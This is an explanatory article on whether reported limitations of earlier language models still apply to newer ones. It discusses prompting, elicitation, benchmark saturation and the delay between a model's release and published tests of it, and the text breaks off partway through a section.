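# Do limitations reported for earlier language models still hold for later ones?

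## What is tested when a language model is said to fail

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Since 2019 researchers have tested language models on arithmetic, logic, medicine, law and many other subjects. Many of their findings are limitation claims, which are statements that a model, or language models in general, cannot do something reliably, or at all. People still cite many of these findings as facts about AI, although newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

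The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a well-known claim of this kind in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a January 2020 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 an unfinished sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, which ended with "the total number is". GPT-2 continued it with "five trophies". In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same words to a newer version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and got "three". Alexander's post, *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, is an early example of a re-test, which means rerunning the test behind an earlier limitation claim on a later model.

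Marcus had drawn the broad conclusion from the trophies and similar prompts that "current systems" have "no real sense of time, or place, or causality". In his reply to the re-test, which appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he granted that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely since GPT-2, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. The re-test does not rule out that the problem remains. What a failure on an old model implies about the models people use now depends on what the test measured, and the same prompt measures different things when typed into GPT-2 and into an AI product of 2026.

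### Continuing a text and answering a question

GPT-2 handles text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones, from a fixed list of 50,257. For any stretch of text, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that real text gets a high probability. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, describes all of this. Nothing in the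 procedure marks one piece of text as a question and the next as its answer. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues documents.

Jan Leike, who then led research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, gave an illustration in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with more things to explain, such as gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On a random web page, the request could well be one item in a list of things to explain, so the output is a reasonable guess at the rest of the page, though it is useless as an answer. Similarly, someone who gives a base model the opening of a story has not asked it anything, even if the story contains a puzzle.

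The clearest example of how much this affects a score is LAMBADA, a test from 2016. Each item is a passage without its last word, which people can supply only if they have read the wider passage. GPT-2, a program that predicts the next word, got 52.66% of the items right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have been its final word. Nothing in the input indicated that the next word had to end the sentence. When the researchers blocked a list of words that are usually followed by more text, accuracy rose to 63.24% with no change to the model.

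*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, also reports that scores depend on the examples in the prompt. On a test of supplying a missing word, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several, each a sentence with a blank followed by an arrow and the missing word. With one example it scored only 72.5%, perhaps because the models need several before the pattern is clear. The format that helped GPT-3 lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. A prompt that helps one model can therefore hurt another, so keeping the wording fixed does not by itself make a comparison fair.

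Only some of Marcus's prompts have this ambiguity. GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus counted as an error. Alexander objected that native speakers in New Jersey rarely say they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a fair guess at how such a text continues. GPT-2 also got the trophies prompt wrong, and that prompt is not ambiguous, because its natural continuation is the right answer.

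### From base models to agents

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 in the tests by Brown and colleagues, it could often do a task it had not been specifically trained for, without any change to its parameters. GPT-2 had shown traces of this ability. Radford and colleagues got it to write rough summaries by adding "TL;DR:" after a news article, and its summary score fell by 6.4 points when they left the hint out. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considered the step to GPT-3 a change in kind. Gwern also complained that bad prompts and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens had lowered its published results, especially in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. If that is right, some of GPT-3's reported weaknesses came from the prompts.

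OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to treat its input as a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. Contractors write good responses to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank several of the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Training a model to follow instructions is called instruction tuning, and OpenAI named the resulting model InstructGPT.

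The contractors preferred a tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 of 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time, or 71% when plain GPT-3 had a prompt with examples. A good prompt therefore provided part of the benefit of tuning. These figures measure preference, a looser standard than accuracy, and tuning at first lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. But OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offers an interpretation relevant to earlier claims about limitations, which is that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompts. Tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, too little to teach much that was new.

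ChatGPT, released in November 2022, put a tuned model behind a chat window, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Most people now used a product rather than a bare model. The company that runs a product can place its own instructions before the user's words, and can replace the model without changing the product's name. Testers could now ask a question and expect an answer rather than a continuation of the text, but it became harder to know exactly which model and instructions had produced the answer.

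The next change reached the market in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which wrote out intermediate steps before answering. A model that answers immediately has to produce the first token of its answer in a single pass. If it writes out intermediate steps first, those steps become part of the text from which it predicts, and later tokens can build on them. Developers trained models to write long passages of such steps, and many products let the user switch this behaviour on or off with a setting called the reasoning mode. A test of long division therefore measures how well the model divides with written working if the mode is on, and without it if the mode is off.

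Giving models tools changed the test again. A model with tools can write a search query or a piece of code, and a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, runs it and adds the result to the text. A model that does this repeatedly, using each result to choose its next step, is called an agent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pointed out in January 2026 that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Success is also judged differently. If a flight-booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The agent can fail because the model chose badly or because the harness passed on its request in the wrong form.

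*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published tests of language models, shows how much the available models changed in three years. Researchers who submitted papers in early 2023 could test GPT-3.5 and the new GPT-4, which had no reasoning setting. By May 2026, the frontier models, the most capable ones publicly available, came with reasoning settings and tools. A 2023 study therefore had no reasoning setting to report, but researchers who turn reasoning off in a 2026 study have chosen to do so, and their result applies to the model with that setting.

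### Scores, failure rates and settings

A benchmark, such as LAMBADA, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right, and the failure rate is the share that it gets wrong. A single question can also have a failure rate, because the program that generates text normally picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In an example from Marcus's essay, a prompt described a man from Delphi, in Greece, and asked GPT-2 to fill in the language he most likely speaks. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

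A single success or failure therefore proves little about a model's ability. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of runs, one run will probably fail, but someone who makes five runs and keeps the best has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Marcus reported that The Economist, for its 2019 "interview" with GPT-2, discarded four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed. Marcus's own list mostly gives one completion per prompt, so it shows that GPT-2 could go wrong on the trophies but not how often it did.

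A result should also name the snapshot tested, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, because a product name covers whichever version the company is running at the time. Models with different names can also give identical answers. In a small private test in 2026, described in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks got the same wrong answer, word for word, from GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 with reasoning off, so those four failures are hardly four independent pieces of evidence.

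The remaining conditions come under elicitation, which is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, including the wording of the prompt, the examples in it, the reasoning mode, the tools, and the number of attempts. The filter on LAMBADA and "TL;DR:" were both elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation. They also calculate that if nine such settings each leave a model with 95% of its performance, and the losses are independent, the model retains 63%. At 90% each, it retains 39%. The calculation is only an illustration, because real settings are not independent: good use of one can make up for the lack of another. But it shows how a tester could get a poor result even when each choice looks reasonable.

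### Improved models and faulty tests

A limitation claim can stop holding either because the models improved or because the first test was faulty and never demonstrated the limitation. As far as one can tell from single runs, the trophies prompt is a case of improvement, because the test was clear, GPT-2 failed it and a later model passed. The cause of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI had made its instruction-tuned models the default by the time Alexander ran the prompt, so the later model probably differed from GPT-2 in both size and kind of training.

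On LAMBADA both reasons were at work, and the published scores let us roughly separate their effects. With no examples given to either model, GPT-3 scored 13 points higher than GPT-2 with the word filter and 24 points higher than GPT-2 without it. Showing GPT-3 what the task was added another 10 points, but that gain came from correcting a fault in the test and is not evidence of progress. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), which introduced the benchmark, selected passages on which several simple language models had already failed, and said that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design". People could still do the task, so the low early scores did reveal a weakness, but the selection exaggerated it.

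InstructGPT falls between the two. If OpenAI is right that GPT-3 already had the abilities, "GPT-3 cannot do this" was false when written, but "GPT-3 does not do this when asked in plain words" was true and stayed true of that model. Whether the claim was wrong from the start or just doesn't hold for later models depends on which one its author meant.

The same confusion can also make a new model look better than it is. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, reports that an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra measured an apparent large gain for a newer model on a task that involved database queries. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software that was lowering the older model's score. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Seeing this required running the older model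 on the repaired test too, because the newer model's high score alone would still have looked like progress.

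## How quickly test results have been overtaken

One way to estimate how long a reported limitation holds is to compare the first and latest scores on a test that models once failed. Two tests suit this well because experts wrote them to be exceptionally hard and their scores have dates.

### First and latest scores on two hard tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Contributors put each question to several leading models, and it went on to human reviewers only if the models failed. In the first results, from January 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 got 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

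Phan and colleagues found "a significant gap" between the models and human experts, but thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025. They therefore allowed that their finding could be out of date within a year.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On Tier 4, the hardest level, models went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months.

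| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | revised |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |

The launch figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI published the next two scores in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The June scores are from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

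Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If none of those 19 could earn a point, the maximum score on the original version was 62%, though it may have been higher because some of the errors may have been minor. The revision raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The rise from 38% to 75% therefore reflects both better models and a corrected test, and the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

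Epoch AI also changed the testing conditions in November 2025, giving models ten times as many tokens to work with because they increasingly ran into the limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records this change and lists a score of 2% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in that run, and Epoch AI's rules generally counted such cases as wrong answers.

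Contamination, when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers, could also raise scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. The difference could be due to chance because there are so few problems, but it doesn't suggest that access helped that model.

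### How fast errors fell

On Humanity's Last Exam the error rate fell from 92% to 25.8% in 22 months. To find the average time it took to halve:

log₂(92 ÷ 25.8) ≈ 1.83 halvings

22 months ÷ 1.83 ≈ 12 months per halving

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the error rate fell from 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, which by the same calculation means it halved in under three months on average. So 12 months can't be treated as a general rate. The FrontierMath figure is also very fragile, because the revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed only one.

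The 12-month figure is rough, mainly because the latest score was obtained with tools and the first without. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview both ways in April 2026. It scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Measured from o1's score 15 months earlier, errors halved every 14 months without tools and every 11 months with them.

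The choice of the last model affects the halving time even more. GPT-6 Astra, which almost completed FrontierMath Tier 4, got only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Using that model in September 2026 would have given a halving time of about 18 months. The starting point makes less difference. The highest score in the paper by Phan and colleagues was o3-mini's 13.4%, on the questions without images. Starting there lengthens the halving time only to about 13 months.

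Filtering out questions that models answered correctly also inflated the first error rate. Models' answers vary between runs, so some questions passed the filter only because a model happened to miss them that time. Phan and colleagues give this as the reason scores were above zero, and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The selection of passages for LAMBADA had the same bias.

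### How long a task models can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of tasks agents can complete. It estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each agent attempt them. It then fits a curve to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's time horizon as the length at which that chance is 50%. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures the tasks' difficulty rather than how long an agent works.

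METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds. METR puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as about 12 hours.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by between three and four each year, and the second by about seven. METR had estimated 165 days for the period since 2023 with its earlier set of tasks, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

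These measurements become unreliable for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks that those models cannot do. METR warns against relying on any reading above 16 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing an error in METR's statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

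### When a test stops separating models

METR's tasks are close to saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer separates models. The most systematic evidence on how long tests last before this happens comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They compare the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

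S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

SE is the statistical uncertainty of the difference between the two scores, and it is larger when a test has fewer questions. S is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high when S is 0.7 or above.

For example, OpenAI's table of results for GPT-6 Astra and its rivals includes GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The best five scores on it range from 93.7% to 96.0%, which gives an S of about 0.93. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best five range from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives an S of about 0.18. OpenAI describes Tier 4 as saturated, and its best model has almost no room left to improve there, but the test still separates that model from the others.

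Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore saturated within two years, while almost half of the oldest had not. The sample may understate the effect of age because it includes only benchmarks that developers still use and that have reasonably current leaderboards, so those that models solved long ago may be missing.

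The count of 29 also depends on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues varied the number of top models or the way they adjusted for test size, only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed little. S measures only how close the scores are to each other, so a test on which five models all score 10% would count as highly saturated, even though every model failed most of it. A limitation claim based on such a test could still be correct.

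### Why there is no expiry date

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, argues against a rule that would ignore test results past a fixed age, such as 18 months, because age "is not an effect size". The "half-lives" in the title are only a metaphor, and the paper estimates no general rate of decay.

Progress differs too much between tasks to be described by a single rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work by agents, up from 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On LifeSciBench, a life-science test, the score rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%. Both scores were well below the maximum, so a ceiling does not explain the small gain.

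A single score that combines many tests is useful for comparing models overall, but it doesn't show whether a particular limitation has gone. In July 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, was 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Yet in OpenAI's table, Fable 5 leads by more than 14 points on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Opus 5 leads by almost 9 on Terminal-Bench Science.

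A new training method can also change the speed of progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, links the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. The post expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Either way, anyone who had extended the older trend would have predicted too little progress. A long run of flat scores is also weak evidence of a permanent limit because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, a test on which all the top models are stuck can become informative again when a new kind of model arrives.

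High scores can overstate a model's ability, because they may not carry over to similar tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected the results, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so the gap does not measure the effect of exposure. Either way, anyone relying on the perfect score would have badly overestimated Astra's performance on the newer flaws.

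*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post, tested Astra without letting it write out intermediate steps. Astra saturated 10 of 37 tests (scoring at least 98%), compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. It still did badly on chess puzzles and sudoku, including some that take people less time than tasks it could do.

### What a finding's age can tell a reader

If a finding about the best models is two years old, newer models have almost certainly replaced the ones tested. Its exact scores probably no longer describe the best available model, particularly if they were low and developers have kept working on the task. This is a good reason to look for a newer result or rerun the test, but it doesn't show that models now succeed or that the original test was faulty.

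How long a claim stays true also depends on its wording. "Language models cannot answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam" was a fair summary in January 2025 but is now false. "Language models cannot answer them reliably" still holds, since Claude Fable 5.2 gets 26% wrong even with tools. If the error rate kept halving every 12 months, which is not guaranteed, it would take more than two years to fall to 5%.

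Iacono suggests sorting claims by type. Scores, rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do are the most likely to change with a new model. Patterns of error may persist even as scores improve, and findings about people, such as how far students trust AI, often last longer. Iacono presents this as a proposal and has not tested whether it predicts when claims go out of date. It fits the example of Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is still correct for GPT-4o but does not apply to current models.

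Even recent test results can quickly become outdated. The 38% that Epoch AI reported for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 was a record in the spring of 2026, but by the end of June it was no longer a usable estimate of what the best models could do.

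## How old findings come to be read as current

An outdated test result does little harm if readers know when the test was run and on which model. Gringras and Salahshoor use an invented example to show how both facts can get lost. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis without a reasoning mode, tools or web search, and their paper omits the exact version. Their abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" (LLMs are large language models), and a newspaper changes this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads either sentence could reasonably conclude that no current AI system can do the job. The researchers reported their finding honestly and the newspaper followed the abstract, but the experiment tested only one small model, without those aids.

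Gringras and Salahshoor invented the example because they had committed in advance not to name any paper as a bad one. The most recent named cases date from 2021.

### A 2017 failure cited as current

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases of research on language technology that describes AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows, which Bowman calls underclaiming. His leading case begins with SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could add text to the passages that misled many of the best systems but not people. Bowman regards this as valuable work that rightly lowered expectations. But Jia and Liang tested systems that predate pretraining, the practice of first training a model on large amounts of general text, which developers have used for GPT-2 and all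 its successors.

Other researchers later tested newer systems on the same altered passages. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered passages, set 1 | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Altered passages, set 2 | 50 | 72 | 77 |

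On the second set, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 50 points to 23 in two years. The added text lowered ReasoNet's score by 31 points compared with the original test, and XLNet's by 12. The weakness Jia and Liang discovered had therefore shrunk a lot by 2019 but not disappeared.

In an award-winning 2020 paper, Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike humans, on unfamiliar kinds of input. Bowman, who found similar statements in other widely cited papers, objects to the word "current" and to the suggestion that the failure is a permanent feature of neural networks, the type of program all these systems are. He shows that a test of 2017 systems could not support a claim about those of 2020. The claim may have been true, since XLNet still lost 12 points and Bowman knew of no results on this data from the best systems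 of 2021.

### Why analysis runs behind

Careful analyses of a model's weaknesses usually appear well after the developer has announced its strengths. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at NAACL 2021, a large conference on language technology. None of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019, about two years before the conference, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in the autumn of 2018. The median time from a model's release to the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. A similar check of EMNLP, another conference, later in 2021 found a delay of about two years. The NAACL sample is too small to estimate the delay precisely, but it suggests that the delay was substantial.

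Some of this delay is reasonable, because analysis takes time and researchers who want to explain an effect often need the model in which others first observed it. Still, some of the papers on BERT could easily have included a newer model, since RoBERTa and DeBERTa have almost the same design and can be analyzed with the same methods. The choice of model could change the conclusion. On one small set of common-sense puzzles, BERT scores slightly below chance and DeBERTa scores 96%.

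Bowman also notes that when a new model appears, researchers tend to deliberately reproduce the previous model's successes, but few people have a reason to retest its failures. Anyone who then reviews the literature finds the newest models' successes beside older models' failures, and may conclude that the successes can't be trusted. This imbalance is weaker for famous hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, because developers compete on them and publish every new score. It probably remains strong for the thousands of smaller tests on which nobody competes.

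### Tests built from a model's mistakes

In the SQuAD case, Jia and Liang's test was sound and later systems did better on it. Another of Bowman's cases concerns tests that never showed what people cited them for. To build an adversarially collected test set, researchers ask people to write questions while a model answers them live, and keep only the questions the model gets wrong. The model therefore scores zero on the finished test, even if it answered 99% of the writers' questions correctly, because the questions it got right were discarded. Similar models will also score badly, whatever their general ability.

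A low score on such a test may not mean that the answers were wrong, because many disagreements between the people who label language data are differences of judgement rather than errors. Bowman concludes that the same method could produce a test on which a careful human would score zero.

Such tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, and perhaps for comparing models. But their scores can mislead when later papers quote them without explaining how the questions were chosen. Bowman's example is a 2020 paper that used results from one of these test sets to claim that language models ignore negation. LAMBADA and Humanity's Last Exam have a milder form of the same selection bias. Bowman also notes that later papers cited a theoretical argument about meaning, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, as if it described measured failures.

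### Motives and consequences

Bowman attributes underclaiming largely to researchers who overreact to hype, becoming too pessimistic after seeing many inflated claims collapse. A more ordinary explanation is that academics in many fields understate earlier work, even where there is no hype to resist. Someone proposing a new method wants the existing ones to look bad, and an old failure is a convenient way to open a paper. One paper that Bowman criticises seems to have cited Jia and Liang for this reason, as a problem that its own method would address, so the citation is unlikely to have been meant to dampen enthusiasm for the technology. Someone writing a long review may also copy an older description of a result without checking whether "state of the art" still applies.

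These explanations fit most of Bowman's examples at least as well as resistance to hype does, and he calls the core problem one of "sloppy communication about results". If that is right, routinely checking each citation will achieve more than appealing to researchers' attitudes. He proposes such a check, in which anyone who describes a failure makes clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

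Bowman's argument about harm doesn't depend on the motive. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications and can see that the model works well for its purposes. If researchers tell the company that the model understands nothing, the company has little reason to believe them when they add that the model is biased against some applicants, even though the second warning may be correct. Bowman also worries that governments and researchers cannot prepare for the effects of more capable systems if they misjudge what the present ones can do. He argues for both effects but has no measurements of either. He also stresses that hype is real and does harm of its own.

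### How far behind published tests are

Three audits published in 2026 measured the delay in much larger or more recent collections of papers. They use different units, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research catalogue for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates for papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. This left 18,574 papers. They compared the tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with that of the frontier model at the time of testing, generally using the most capable model if a paper tested several.

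The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

The estimated gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not report. Only 18.4% of the papers that the auditors could read in full gave a date. For the others, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. If they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rose to 14.84. The 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score had a median gap of 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure, and at least a quarter of them had no gap. These papers may not be typical, since medical researchers report dates far more often than coding researchers do,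 but their median does not rely on assumed dates. The audit gives good evidence that published tests lag behind the frontier and that the lag is growing, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The auditors classed 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of those papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others say only "ChatGPT", which the auditors counted as GPT-3.5 although the product had moved to newer models. When they used each paper's date to interpret the name, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

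The lag comes partly from slow publication and partly from researchers' choice of models. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available at the estimated time of testing. Cost or access may explain the choice, but the audit did not cover reasons.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the evaluation lag, which is the time between the release of the newest model a study tests and the study's publication. They collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They searched titles and abstracts for model names, which gave them a lag for 5,775 records. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months)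 in the spring of 2026.

Some of this increase would have happened even if researchers had changed nothing. If a developer stops updating a family of models, every new study of that family has a lag one quarter longer than a study published a quarter earlier. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they were using in 2023. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the expected growth that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was

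(0.753 − 0.329) ÷ 0.753 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. To keep the lag constant they would have had to avoid all of it.

Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical study, tested models that were older at publication than those in any other kind of study that collects new data. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After adjusting for publication date, the trials' models were 4.62 quarters older than those in the comparison group of other empirical studies. This estimate is not very stable, since comparing averages rather than medians gave a difference of 1.57 quarters, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

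Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. In their data, 62% of trials tested a family that the developer had stopped updating, against 16% of preprints, and among studies of families still under development, the trials were no further behind. But that last group included only 22 trials, and the two explanations are hard to separate. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was a natural choice, and published in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the delay came from the time the trial took. Vague model names also affect the results, because the method treats "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as one family and only half of the trials specified a version in the title or abstract.

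Iacono's audit, the smallest, is the only one that measured how often researchers update their results before publication. Iacono chose 40 studies by hand, all published between July 2025 and July 2026, to cover a wide range of tasks. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication (395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Studies published quickly sometimes still used old models. One journal article came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on a single day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old.

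Thirty-five of the 40 studies included a model whose developer had released a successor by the time of publication. Only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Because Iacono selected and coded the studies alone, these numbers can't be generalized to the whole field, but they do suggest that retesting before publication is possible but uncommon.

### From one model to "AI"

A result published late need not mislead readers if its wording shows what the researchers tested. Iacono contrasts two ways of reporting the same score. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" can become false as new models are released, because it is a present-tense claim about a changing group.

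The second sentence is a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" drawn from tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their collection have class-level conclusions, give or take about five percentage points. An AI model classified the abstracts, and the auditors corrected its count for the errors they found by comparing it with 231 papers that people had classified. Among those 231, the share was 53.2%. The odds of a class-level conclusion also rose by about 23% with each year of publication, while the available models were becoming more varied.

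Some general conclusions are reasonable. A team that finds the same error in ten models from five developers has better grounds for generalizing than a team that tested only GPT-4o mini. The audit counts both conclusions the same way, whether or not they are justified.

Readers often cannot find the missing details even in the full paper. Among papers that the auditors could read in full and that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted how often four problems occur together: a paper tested a model at least 12 ECI points behind the frontier, used or reported its settings inadequately, drew a conclusion about the whole class of models, and did not compare the model with people. Among papers where they would have expected a comparison with people, 8.9% had all four problems. The share rises to 36.8% if a paper needs only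 one of the last two problems in addition to the first two.

### Whether old models explain the negative findings

Gringras and Salahshoor expected to find that the literature is pessimistic because researchers test weak models, and they registered this hypothesis before their analysis. If it were right, papers with negative conclusions would have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

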